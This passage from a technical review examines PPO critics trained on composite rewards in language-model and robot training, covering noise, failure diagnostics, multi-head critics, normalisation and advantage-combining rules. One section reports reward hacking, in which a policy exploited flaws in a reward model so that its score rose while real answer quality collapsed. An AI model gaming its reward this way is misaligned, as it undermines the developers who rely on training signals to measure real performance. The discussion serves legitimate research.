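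In these runs, ordinary PPO used λ = 1 and made only one policy update per batch. Setting λ = 1 avoided the bias that comes with a lower λ, and with a single update per batch, clipping had almost no effect. A bad critic could therefore harm PPO mainly by making the advantages noisier.

Zhou and colleagues ran each method only once per task in this comparison, so gains of one or two points could easily come from chance, especially as the table lists each run's best score. Those peak scores also leave out the collapses that followed, which are the main evidence for the method.

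Another test repeated the coding task with three different critic initialisations. None of the three EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the three runs of the strongest baseline did. That baseline was PPO with truncated answers dropped for the policy only. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If both methods were equally prone to collapse and two of the six runs collapsed, both would be baseline runs one time in five. The number of processors also differed between runs.

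An ablation on the same coding task gives more specific support for the noise correction. Without it, performance dropped and then recovered when the critic used one mini-batch, but collapsed permanently when it used four. With the correction, both versions kept their gains. Splitting the batch is therefore risky without the correction, and the parts of EasyPPO depend on each other.

### Signs of a failing critic

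The most common diagnostic is explained variance. In Yang and colleagues' T1 run without a critic warm-up, it was negative for about half of the run. In EasyPPO's coding run, it rose steadily after the warm-up and the critic's gradient shrank, whereas explained variance swung sharply in the other runs.

A high explained variance doesn't prove that the critic is useful. Suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% on the rest. A critic that predicts these rates from the prompt alone has an explained variance of 0.64, even though its predictions stay constant within each answer. Explained variance can also rise when the policy collapses, because its results may become very predictable. In Zhou and colleagues' coding run with the critic from *Start Classifying*, explained variance approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed. On the search task, it stayed positive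 while performance declined.

The size of the critic's gradient is also ambiguous because, by the formula above, noisier returns enlarge it even if the critic is perfect. They can also lower the critic's explained variance. A sudden change in either measure is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the critic's error or noise in the returns.

Some faults show up more clearly in other measurements. Yuan and colleagues found the fault in their runs by plotting advantages against token position, which needs no extra rollouts. Rising truncation shows up in the share of unfinished answers and in the average reward over all answers, but not in the average over completed answers. Zheng and colleagues recommend watching answer length, the KL divergence from the reference model and the policy's perplexity (how unpredictable its text is under its own probabilities), because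 the reward and the training losses can look healthy during a collapse. Answers became longer and more predictable in their failed runs but shorter in Yuan and colleagues' runs, so a sharp change in length in either direction deserves attention.

The most direct test is to compare the critic's predictions with the average result of many continuations, as Li, Yan and colleagues did, but generating them takes a lot of compute. Runs that already sample several answers to each prompt can do a limited version of this test without generating more answers, by comparing the critic's prediction before the first token with the group's average reward. With 16 answers and a 50% chance of success, that average has a standard error of 0.125, which is too large to judge the critic on one prompt. Over a whole batch, though, the comparison can reveal predictions that are consistently too high or too low.

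## What goes wrong when one critic must predict a sum of several rewards?

Developers often want an answer to be helpful, safe, correctly formatted and short all at once, but PPO maximises a single number. They therefore add the separate rewards into a composite reward,

R(x, y) = Σₖ wₖRₖ(x, y),

where Rₖ is one reward component and wₖ is its weight.

The reward in ordinary RLHF is already a sum of the reward model's score, with a weight of 1, and the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, with a weight of −β. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the value head learns to predict the return with the KL penalties included. Critics in standard RLHF therefore already predict a sum of rewards, and many of them have worked.

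### Why an exact critic of the sum loses nothing

Let Gₖ be the return that component k produces after an unfinished answer s, and let μₖ(s) be its average. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the true value of the composite reward is

μ(s) = E[ Σₖ wₖGₖ | s ] = Σₖ wₖμₖ(s).

This holds even if the components are correlated or conflict. Action values and advantages add up in the same way. The policy gradient weights each token by its total advantage and uses no other information about the rewards, so one critic that predicted μ exactly would serve the policy as well as a separate exact critic for each component.

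Suppose one unfinished answer has an expected helpfulness of 5 and an expected safety penalty of −2, while another has an expected helpfulness of 3 and no expected penalty. An accurate critic of the sum predicts a value of 3 for both, which is correct because these weights make them equally good. A sum can't express some aims, such as rejecting every unsafe answer however helpful it is, and no critic of the sum can correct that fault in the objective.

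Any harm from the critic must therefore arise because it learns imperfectly. Even then, adding rewards causes no interference in the simplest case. Suppose each component has its own linear value head, uₖ, on fixed features h, trained by plain gradient descent with learning rate η:

uₖ ← uₖ − η(uₖ·h − Gₖ)h.

Multiplying by wₖ and adding up the components gives

Σₖ wₖuₖ ← Σₖ wₖuₖ − η( Σₖ wₖuₖ·h − Σₖ wₖGₖ )h,

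which is exactly the update for a single head trained on the sum. If the two versions start with the same total prediction, they keep making the same total prediction after every step, noise included.

Real critics differ from this case because they train the features as well as the head, and different rewards may need different features. They also use Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps, and they often cap the gradient or the change in each prediction. Adding a noisy reward makes the total harder to predict under any design, but a single head can add to that difficulty only through complications like these.

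### An example with three components

Suppose the reward is the sum of three independent components, each with a weight of 1. The helpfulness score has a variance of 1. The format bonus is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The safety penalty is −5 in 10% of answers and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 25 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.25. Because the components are independent, the variance of the total reward is the sum of their variances, 3.5.

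| Component | Average | Variance | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 0 | 1 | 29% |
| Format bonus | 0.5 | 0.25 | 7% |
| Safety penalty | −0.5 | 2.25 | 64% |

Before the first token, the critic can't predict any of this variation, so all of it is noise. Zhou and colleagues' split of the critic's gradient implies that even a critic with exact value estimates then gets squared gradients proportional to 3.5, and 64% of that comes from the penalty.

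Learning to predict the format bonus reduces the critic's loss very little. Ignoring it adds at most 0.25 to the squared error, and the explained variance could still reach 0.93 if the critic predicted everything else. The average format bonus and the average safety penalty also cancel, so a critic that predicted neither would still get the overall average right. Its error would appear only later in an answer, once the text showed whether the format was right or the content unsafe.

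Learning about the format also takes more data. The true values of openings that guarantee the right format and openings that rule it out differ by 1, but the helpfulness and safety rewards have a combined standard deviation of 1.8. The critic therefore needs about 26 answers of each kind before the difference is twice its standard error. A head trained on the format bonus alone could learn the difference from one answer of each kind. At λ = 1, however, the policy's advantages would still contain the noise from helpfulness and safety, because they use the observed return.

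Adam can turn this noise into slower learning because it divides each step by roughly the typical size of recent gradients. When noise dominates the gradient, adding the safety penalty increases that size by a factor of √(3.5/1.25), or about 1.67, so the critic's average progress on helpfulness and format per update falls by about 40%. A higher learning rate would restore the speed but also enlarge the noisy part of each step.

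A reward's variance scales with the square of its weight. Doubling the weight of the format bonus raises its variance from 0.25 to 1 and its share of the total from 7% to 24%. But changing the weights also changes the objective the policy optimises, so developers can't choose them only to make the critic's task easier. At its original weight, the format bonus would account for only 7% of the reward variance even with a perfect critic or no critic, so slow progress on format may reflect the weights rather than a fault in the critic.

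Components are rarely independent. In general,

Var(R) = Σₖ wₖ²Var(Rₖ) + 2 Σⱼ﹤ₖ wⱼwₖCov(Rⱼ, Rₖ).

If unsafe answers score 1.33 points higher on helpfulness than safe ones, the covariance between the helpfulness score and the safety penalty is −0.6, and the total variance falls from 3.5 to 2.3. If they score 1.33 points lower, the total variance rises to 4.7. Conflicting rewards can therefore give the critic a less noisy target, even though they make it harder for the policy to do well on all of them.

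### Rare penalties

A rare penalty produces a few large errors. Suppose one answer in ten is unsafe and receives a penalty of −5, while safe answers receive 0. If the critic predicts the average penalty, −0.5, a safe answer gives an error of 0.5 and an unsafe one gives an error of 4.5 in the opposite direction. These errors average to zero because safe answers are nine times as common.

If a program capped each answer's error at 1, the pushes would balance when the critic predicted about −0.11, since 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.1 × 1, so the critic would expect too small a penalty. Programs usually cap the gradient for a whole mini-batch instead, which distorts the prediction less but tends to shift it in the same direction.

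Rare penalties may also be missing from most updates. If 1% of answers are unsafe, about 72% of mini-batches of 32 answers contain none. The critic's prediction then rises slowly until an unsafe answer lowers it sharply.

The KL penalty can also be large on rare occasions, because the log-ratio has no upper limit. If the reference model gives a token a one-in-a-million chance and the policy gives it 50%, the log-ratio is about 13. At β = 0.05, the penalty for that one token is 0.66. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) lists this kind of problem among its failure modes, warning that long-tailed rewards combined with unclipped KL penalties can lead the policy to produce degenerate text. The warning doesn't establish whether the critic or the policy fails first.

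### Rewards that arrive at different times

Because the KL penalty applies at every token, the expected remaining penalty shrinks as the answer goes on. Suppose the log-ratio averages 0.02 per token and β = 0.05. A 1,000-token answer then has a total penalty of 1, so future penalties contribute −1 to the true value before the first token, −0.5 halfway through and 0 at the end. The critic has to learn this changing contribution, which depends on how much longer the answer will run, as well as predict the final score.

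If λ is below 1, a distant final score also loses weight in a token's advantage, while nearby penalties keep most of their weight. A lower λ might suit the frequent penalties and a higher λ might suit the final score, but a single critic that predicts the sum allows only one λ.

*RobotKeyframing* (2024), which applies PPO to robot locomotion, puts frequent and sparse rewards into separate groups and gives each group its own critic. It also normalises each group's advantages before adding them. This changes how much each group counts, so any improvement may come from the reweighting rather than from better value predictions.

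### Weights that change during training

When developers change the reward weights during training, the critic's target moves even if the policy stays the same. A change of Δwₖ in one weight changes the true value by Δwₖμₖ(s).

Suppose the format bonus's weight rises from 1 to 3. The value of a text with a 90% chance of the right format rises by 1.8, and that of a text with a 10% chance rises by 0.2, so the critic's old predictions are too low by these amounts. If both kinds of text are equally common, normalising the advantages removes the average error of 1 but leaves errors of 0.8 in opposite directions. The critic has to relearn these values from new answers. If it predicted each component separately, those predictions would only need to be added up with the new weights.

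A policy can still improve when the reward weights change during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts the weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity during training, and reports better trade-offs among the three than its baselines achieve. The comparison is between trained policies, so it doesn't show how well a critic would predict the weighted sum as the weights change.

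### Does a shared head learn slowly or finish worse?

Reports of "instability" can mean that learning reaches the usual performance late, that it levels off at a lower performance, or that it collapses and loses performance it had already gained.

The most direct comparison of critics comes from image generation. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) used PPO to train models that turn random noise into an image over several steps. Their critic predicts the final reward from the partly finished image. They compared a single value head for all rewards with a separate small head for each reward on a shared network.

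The model is Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the three rewards have equal weights. CLIP measures how well the image matches the prompt, HPSv2.1 predicts human preference, and GenEval gives 1 if the image contains the requested objects, numbers and colours and 0 otherwise. The table also includes scores from before training and from separate runs that each optimised only one reward.

| Training | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
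|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2250 | 0.1727 | 0.1558 |
| Three rewards, shared head | 0.2804 | 0.3138 | 0.4238 |
| Three rewards, separate heads | 0.2896 | 0.3441 | 0.4986 |
| One reward at a time | 0.3431 | 0.3912 | 0.6392 |

With a shared head, PPO achieved 78% to 86% of the improvement it did with separate heads, depending on the reward. Liang and colleagues report that the shared head consistently made PPO slow, but they don't report a collapse. Training lasted 300 iterations, so we can't tell from the final scores whether the shared head would eventually have caught up. On all three rewards, PPO with the shared head scored higher than DDPO, a method without a critic, but lower than GRPO.

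With separate heads, combining rewards still caused about two-thirds of the drop in GenEval score seen with a shared head. The score was 0.639 when GenEval was the only reward, 0.499 with separate heads and 0.424 with a shared head. Some drop was likely in any case, because the single-reward runs devoted every image to one reward.

The differences between heads are also similar in size to the effects of changing the critic's warm-up. The shared head lowered the GenEval score by 0.075. In a separate test with GenEval as the only reward, skipping the warm-up lowered the score by 0.097, and extending it from 15 to 100 iterations lowered the score by 0.046. Liang and colleagues report one number per setting, with no measure of variation between runs.

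They attribute the shared head's slow progress to the rewards' different scales and the different visual qualities they measure. Scale alone doesn't explain the results well. GenEval's scores of 0 and 1 probably vary much more between images than CLIP's scores do, so GenEval should dominate a shared squared-error loss, yet it lost the largest share of its improvement.

Another possible explanation is that each image received only one of the three rewards, so the shared head was not predicting a sum. Each prompt in the training data carried a reward type, and only GenEval prompts came with the list of objects or colours needed to check the image. With one reward per image, a shared head would have had to infer from the prompt which reward applied, whereas separate heads could keep the reward types apart.

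Predicting a sum of several rewards would resemble training one robot policy on many tasks. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) reports that frequent rewards make such training harder for the critic, because reward distributions and gradient sizes differ between tasks. Addressing these problems helped when rewards were frequent but made little difference when they were sparse. Most rewards in RLHF are sparse, so this is weak evidence that unequal scales cause serious trouble there.

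Robot experiments in which the rewards were actually summed also suggest that learning is slower with a single critic. *Embrace Collisions* (2025) trained a humanoid robot to copy human motions, with rewards for the task, smooth movement and safety. A single critic trained on the sum took much longer to reach similar performance to several critics, though the paper also reports lower success rates and sudden spikes in joint acceleration with the single critic.

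Such comparisons are easy to confound. *Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026) compared one critic with two on a humanoid that walks and handles objects. The two versions also differed in their PPO update, curriculum, reward weights and control of the arms and fingers, and each was run only once. Yardımcı concludes that the comparison cannot separate the effect of the critic from that of the update rule.

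### PPO on summed rewards in dementia care

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model to talk to simulated dementia patients. Another language model scored each dialogue for progress on the care task, respectful care and the patient's state at the end. After each turn, the trained model also received a reward if the patient's distress or resistance had fallen, and a safety violation subtracted 5 points.

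PPO and GRPO both received the sum of all these rewards at the end of the dialogue. GDPO normalised each kind of reward separately before adding them. The results below come from dialogues in 200 new scenarios, which another language model judged.

| Method | Care quality | Dialogue quality | Dialogues with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on examples only | 0.57 | 0.67 | 14.1% |
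| PPO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 12.3% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 0.70 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 0.74 | 7.6% |

PPO improved care and safety over the starting model but made the dialogue less natural and convincing. Its final result was worse than GRPO's, though there was no sign of a collapse in the scores.

The critic is only one possible reason. PPO's value head started from random weights, was trained alongside the policy and shared the policy's network, which had already lowered reward in Stiennon and colleagues' tests. Song and colleagues also did not normalise PPO's rewards, whereas GRPO compared each dialogue's total reward with those of nine other dialogues in the same scenario and divided the difference by their standard deviation.

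Based on the reported ranges, the total reward could range from −11 to 26, so an untrained value head could start with errors of many points. If the gradients of the policy and critic losses were clipped together, large value errors would also shrink the policy's part of each update.

Putting all the rewards at the end also discarded information about individual turns. If the patient's distress level is Dₜ after turn t, the turn's reward is Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ. Added up over the dialogue, these rewards reduce to

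(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − D_T,

where D_T is the level after the last turn. The same happens with resistance. PPO therefore received only the overall change in the patient's state, and the critic had to infer which turns had caused it.

How well it could do so depends on whether each step was a turn or a token. Song and colleagues leave this unclear, describing PPO's advantages as applying to turns in one place and to tokens in another. They used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so if each step was a turn, the final reward kept about 61% of its weight in the advantage of the first of nine turns. If each step was a token, the reward's direct effect on the first turn was practically zero.

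PPO also had a lower KL coefficient (0.02, against 0.04 for GRPO and GDPO) and was the only method with an extra reward for varied token choices. All three methods used the same starting model, scenarios and patient simulator. Each was run three times, which makes the differences in results less likely to be due to chance but doesn't remove these confounds.

The gap in care quality between PPO and GDPO is 0.13 points, and 0.07 of that is the gap between GRPO and GDPO. Neither GRPO nor GDPO has a critic, so adding rewards can also cause trouble in the policy's update. *GDPO*, the paper that introduced the method, points out that GRPO can assign the same advantage to different combinations of rewards.

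Song and colleagues also show how one reward can dominate another. If the score for the care task has a variance of about 4 and a turn's distress reward has a variance of about 0.3, the turn reward contributes less than 10% of the signal. This is close to the format bonus's 7% in the earlier example. The imbalance can occur with or without a critic.

### Collapse without a critic

For models that write out their reasoning, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) counts a run as collapsed if average reasoning length falls below a set limit, such as 500 tokens on one mathematics benchmark, while accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more.

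The runs used GRPO, which has no critic. Every version that penalised the length of wrong answers collapsed. This happened by step 800 even with a weight of 0.01, when the reward for a correct answer was 30 times stronger. Rewarding only correct answers prevented this main failure but did not guarantee stability.

Such a small weight probably mattered because standard GRPO divides the rewards for a prompt by their standard deviation. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, the rewards differ only in the length penalty, and the division scales those differences to unit standard deviation, however small the penalty's weight. Whatever the cause, a language model trained with PPO on a composite reward could collapse for reasons unrelated to its critic.

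### Collapse with a critic

For PPO, the clearest measured collapse comes from the usual combination of a reward model's score and a KL penalty. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on the raw score. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user instructions, a judge model preferred its answers to the starting model's only 0.1% of the time, after correcting for length.

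Fu and colleagues then limited the reward to between 0 and 1 by applying the logistic function to the difference between the answer's score and a reference answer's score. The win rate rose to 70.8%, and the critic's loss was steadier. They attribute the steadier loss to less variable returns. Their theorem limits the variance of the return to 1/(1 − γ)² if every token's reward is between −1 and 1, but that limit becomes infinite as γ approaches 1, the usual setting in RLHF. The variance of the final reward is still at most 0.25, because that reward is between 0 and 1.

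The reward model's score kept rising while the win rate fell, so the policy was exploiting flaws in the reward model. An accurate critic would not prevent this, and the experiments do not show that the critic caused the collapse. The bounded reward helped less with GRPO, which Fu and colleagues take as evidence that bounding the reward works partly by steadying the critic.

Controlling the scale of the rewards was not enough. Dividing them by their running standard deviation gave a win rate of 0.03%, and clipping them to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave 0%. The clipping limits moved as the policy's scores rose, whereas the logistic function's upper limit stayed at 1. Giving the second component more weight, by raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, also improved the win rate. The number of components was the same in all these experiments.

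There is also a direct report of failure after developers added a component. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of answer length in RLHF, added a term to the reward model's score that favoured short answers:

R′ = R + (1 − length/N)σ.

N is the length of the longest desired answer, and σ is a running average of the rewards' standard deviation. The paper reports that penalising length often led to convergence failure, meaning the reward did not rise during training. These runs never learned properly, as opposed to learning and then losing performance.

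For answers within the desired length, the new term lies between 0 and σ. Its standard deviation is therefore at most half of σ, so it probably didn't overwhelm the critic with noise. The paper's explanation is that much of PPO's usual gain comes from longer answers, and a length penalty stops PPO from raising its score that way. The experiment did not test the critic separately.

Xu, Wu and colleagues, in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, say that existing methods for aligning models with several values are often unstable. These methods include direct preference optimisation, which trains on preferences without a critic, so this broader claim does not identify the critic as the source of the instability.

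A controlled test would train the same language model with the same rewards, reward weights and policy update, and change only whether the critic predicts the sum or each component. It would need several runs long enough to distinguish slow learning from collapse. I have not found a test of this kind that demonstrates collapse from a single critic.

*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) has the closest published set-up. It trains a language model on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for length. Ordinary PPO has a single value head for the sum, while the alternative has one head per reward and its own rule for combining the advantages, so any difference between them reflects both changes. The PPO set-up also has no critic warm-up, and in VAPO's tests, removing the warm-up was enough to cause a collapse even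 with only one reward.

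## Does a separate value estimate for each reward help?

Developers can separate the rewards in the critic even when the policy optimises their sum. They can train a critic for each reward, or give one critic a separate value head for each. A simpler option is to keep a single head and leave some rewards out of what it predicts.

The memory costs differ enormously. A value head, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it, has one weight for each of the network's internal features plus a constant:

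V(s) = w·h(s) + b.

With 4,096 features, that makes 4,097 parameters, or about 66 kB at 16 bytes each. The totals below are for three rewards and a critic of 7 billion parameters.

| Design | Critic memory | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| A full critic for each reward | 336 GB | Rewards stop competing for the same features and the same output |
| One critic with three heads | 112 GB, plus 0.13 MB | Rewards stop competing for the same output |
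| One head that omits some rewards | 112 GB | The omitted rewards stop adding noise to the critic's training |

Using a full critic for each of three rewards also triples the critic's computation. T1, the system of Yang and colleagues, already needs about 2.2 terabytes for its one critic. Adding a second critic for a second reward would double that, while adding a second head to the existing critic would need almost nothing more. *MAVIS* (2025) trains a separate value model for each objective of a language model, but it uses them to guide which tokens the model generates, not to train the policy with PPO.

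### Component advantages add up to the ordinary advantage

Each component k has its own residual, advantage and loss. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses this form:

δₖ,ₜ = rₖ,ₜ + γVₖ(sₜ₊₁) − Vₖ(sₜ)

Âₖ,ₜ = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δₖ,ₜ₊ₗ

Loss = ½ Σₖ (Vₖ(sₜ) − Gₖ,ₜ)²

Here Gₖ,ₜ is the training target for component k. Multiplying each residual by its reward's weight and adding them up gives

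Σₖ wₖδₖ,ₜ = Σₖ wₖrₖ,ₜ + γ Σₖ wₖVₖ(sₜ₊₁) − Σₖ wₖVₖ(sₜ),

which is the ordinary residual for the composite reward, with Σₖ wₖVₖ as the critic. If every component uses the same γ and λ, the weighted advantages also add up to the ordinary advantage.

Suppose the score of 1 in the earlier four-token example was a helpfulness score of 2 plus a length penalty of −1. At each token, the two heads' predictions below add up to the earlier prediction (0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8). At λ = 0.5, their advantages also add up to the earlier ones.

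| Token | Helpfulness prediction | Length prediction | Helpfulness advantage | Length advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.3875 | −0.0875 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | −0.9 | 0.175 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.1 | −0.8 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.7 | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Splitting the prediction therefore changes nothing by itself. It can help if the separate heads learn more accurate predictions, or if developers treat the components differently, for instance by normalising each advantage separately or choosing a different λ for each component. With λ = 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for length, the second token's advantage is 0.7 + 0.025 = 0.725, which is higher than any single λ would give.

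If λ is 1 for every reward component, each value head serves only as a baseline, so the only benefit of more accurate predictions is less noise, at least before clipping and normalisation.

### Do separate heads learn better?

*Reward-Wise Value Estimation for Multi-Reward Optimization in Large Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, gives the critic one head per reward. Its abstract reports that this consistently improved both the policy and the critic in PPO training on mathematics and multi-turn search tasks, but gives no figures. It also states a theorem that the multi-head loss has a lower irreducible error than the single-head loss, without listing the assumptions.

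Irreducible error is the loss that remains when every prediction is exact, because the returns are noisy. Whether it is lower for separate heads than for a single head depends on how the rewards are correlated. In the earlier example with helpfulness, format and safety, an exact single head has an error of 3.5, the variance of the total. Three exact heads have errors of 1, 0.25 and 2.25, which also add up to 3.5. If unsafe answers tend to be more helpful, the single head's error falls to 2.3 while the sum for the three heads stays at 3.5. If they tend to be less helpful, the single head's error rises to 4.7.

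Averaging the three losses instead of adding them gives 1.17, which is lower in all three cases, but only because the sum is divided by three. This shrinks the useful part of the gradient as much as the noise. Exact heads would help the policy no more than an exact single critic, so any benefit must come from how quickly or accurately the heads learn.

*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* tests this more directly in an ablation that adds the second head first and then the new rule for combining advantages. The model has 8 billion parameters. On mathematics, the length reward is for staying within 8,000 tokens. The tool-use task replaces the length reward with one that falls as the model makes more tool calls.

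| Method | Maths accuracy | Answers within the length limit | Tool-use accuracy | Tool calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.6% | 64.1% | 84.19% | 1.40 |
| PPO, one head | 54.5% | 83.6% | 86.25% | 0.37 |
| PPO, two heads | 55.7% | 87.2% | 86.84% | 0.41 |
| Two heads and a new combining rule | 61.1% | 90.2% | 88.25% | 0.56 |

Ordinary PPO made answers shorter but lowered accuracy on mathematics by 3.1 points. The second head recovered 1.2 of those points, and the new combining rule added another 5.4. On tool use, the second head added 0.6 points and the rule 1.4. The ablation gives one figure per setting, so the gains from the second head alone could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that most of the loss came from the way PPO combined the rewards, and that a better critic could recover only a little of it.

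### Heads that supply missing information

Separate value heads can bring much larger gains when the choice of head gives the critic information that its input lacks. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) studies a policy that learns in several environments at once. The same input can lead to different average returns in different environments, and a critic whose input doesn't identify the environment has to predict a value in between, such as 2 when the averages are 1 and 3. Most actions then seem bad in the first environment and good in the second, whatever their merits.

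The paper analyses simple choice problems in which the same action is best in every environment. For a fixed policy, the average update is the same whether training uses no baseline, a value shared across environments, or each environment's own value. All three eventually lead to the best policy, but individual runs can take very different paths. Across 16 video games from the Procgen benchmark, giving the critic an environment index and separate heads raised the normalised return on unseen levels by 40.8%.

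Each of these heads covers one environment, whereas a composite reward gives every answer several rewards at once. A language model's critic can also usually infer the kind of task from the prompt, so the 40.8% is a poor guide to what reward heads would achieve. The result may be more relevant to the image experiments of Liang and colleagues, where each image received only one type of reward and separate heads beat a shared one.

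### Large rewards can still dominate the shared network

Separate heads keep each reward's noise out of the other heads' weights, but not out of the network below them. If head k has weights uₖ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the shared features h is

Σₖ (Vₖ − Gₖ) uₖ.

If the heads' weight vectors have similar lengths and the rewards are independent, as in the three-component example, the safety penalty still supplies 64% of the noise in this gradient and the format bonus only 7%, the same shares as with a single head. The format head can learn quickly if the features already show whether the format is right, but if they don't, the format bonus has little influence on which features the network learns.

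The units of each head's target also matter. Suppose a length penalty is 0.001 times the number of tokens, and answer length has a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens. The penalty adds a variance of 1 to the composite reward. But if the penalty's head predicts the raw number of tokens, its target has a variance of 1,000,000, and the other heads hardly affect the shared network. The multi-head critic could then do worse than a single head. Training the head to predict the weighted penalty avoids this.

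If the value heads also share the policy's network, the policy may get worse too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the critic's loss dominates a shared network, the network's features may become good for predicting returns but poor for choosing actions.

A method called PopArt addresses differences in scale by rescaling the critic's targets. It keeps a running mean m and standard deviation d for each target, and trains the head to predict (G − m)/d. The program multiplies the head's output by d and adds m to recover a prediction in the original units. When new data change the statistics to m′ and d′, PopArt also adjusts the head:

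w′ = (d/d′) w,

b′ = (d b + m − m′)/d′.

This keeps the recovered prediction the same. For example, if the head's output is 3 with m = 0 and d = 1, and the statistics change to m′ = 1 and d′ = 2, the adjusted output is 1. The prediction is still 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. Without the adjustment, the prediction would change to 2 × 3 + 1 = 7.

Using PopArt on each head gives all three rewards in the example a target variance of 1, so the format reward's share of the noise in the shared network rises from 7% to a third. The policy's objective doesn't change, because the program computes the advantages in the original units. A single head can also use PopArt, but rescaling the total doesn't change the balance between its components.

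*Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation* (2019), an early paper on critics with one output per reward, compresses large values with a curve instead:

f(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + εx,

where ε is small. A curve can distort averages if the critic trains directly on compressed returns. Suppose the safety penalty is −5 in 10% of answers, so its average is −0.5. Ignoring ε, the compressed penalty is −1.45 and its average is −0.145. Reversing the compression gives −0.31, so the critic would underestimate the penalty. PopArt avoids this error because it only shifts and scales the targets.

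### Robot critics and separate normalisation

Much of the work on separate value estimates comes from outside language modelling. In the hybrid reward architecture, an early version, each value head estimated its own reward as if all future actions would be chosen to maximise that reward. If one of two actions earns a helpfulness point and the other a safety point, the heads predict 1 each, for a total of 2, although neither action earns both points. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trained a two-legged robot, made every head evaluate the same policy. PPO with several value heads does this automatically, since all the heads learn from the current policy's rollouts.

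Later robot systems applied the idea to PPO. *RobotKeyframing* credits its multi-critic design to Martinez-Piazuelo and colleagues. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses three critics for a legged robot with an arm, one each for walking, arm movement and the timing of foot contacts. The timing rewards have their own critic because they are sparser than the others. *APEX* (2025) uses two heads, one for imitating recorded motion and one for the task.

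The reported advantages of such designs are hard to interpret. In Yardımcı's comparison of one critic with two, the robot with two critics reached its targets 3.5 times as fast in the standing test, but only 1.3 times as fast when the single-critic robot controlled its own fingers. The two versions also differed in other ways, which may fully explain even the smaller gap. Yardımcı calls for a test that changes only the critic, with at least three runs of each version.

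Like RobotKeyframing, APEX and the three-critic system normalise each group's advantages before adding them. The combined advantage is then

Σₖ αₖ (Âₖ − mean of Âₖ) / (standard deviation of Âₖ),

so the effective weight on component k is αₖ divided by the standard deviation of its advantages. APEX sets both α values to 0.5, for instance, but the balance between imitation and the task still depends on the two standard deviations.

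In the three-component example, the standard deviations before the first token are 1 for helpfulness, 0.5 for format and 1.5 for safety. With every αₖ equal to 1, the effective weights become 1, 2 and 0.67. The penalty for an unsafe answer was five times the penalty for a wrong format, but is now only 1.7 times as large (3.33 against 2). If the policy learns to get the format right 99% of the time, the standard deviation of the format bonus falls to about 0.1 and its effective weight rises to 10. The penalty for a wrong format is then three times the penalty for an unsafe answer.

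The critic's accuracy also affects these weights. At λ = 1, a value head with an explained variance of 0.75 halves the standard deviation of its component's advantages, which doubles the component's effective weight. Two runs with the same rewards can therefore optimise different objectives because one has a better critic.

Correlated rewards cause a further problem. If two rewards measure nearly the same quality, normalising each one separately counts that quality twice. *GEOMA*, by Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues, raises this objection to GDPO, which normalises rewards separately but has no critic.

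### Giving one reward priority

Separate advantages also allow combining rules that a single total does not. Suppose a token has a correctness advantage of 0.3 and a weighted length advantage of −0.5. The sum is −0.2, so PPO makes the token less likely even though it helps the answer to be correct. Primary Advantage Policy Optimization (PAPO), the rule behind the gains in the ablation, prevents the secondary reward from reversing the sign in this way. It adds the two advantages if their signs agree. If they conflict, it uses

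Â = Â₁ [ 1 − tanh( α|Â₂| / |Â₁| ) ],

where Â₁ is the advantage for the primary reward, Â₂ is the one for the secondary reward and α is the secondary reward's weight. (A small constant prevents division by zero.) The function tanh stays below 1, so the secondary reward can shrink the primary advantage but never reverse it. In the example, the result is about 0.02.

PAPO normalises the advantages after combining them, which can still change the sign of a token's advantage. But tokens with a positive primary advantage always keep a higher combined advantage than tokens with a negative one. PAPO trains each value head on its own reward and applies the combination rule only when it updates the policy, because many different pairs of advantages give the same combined number.

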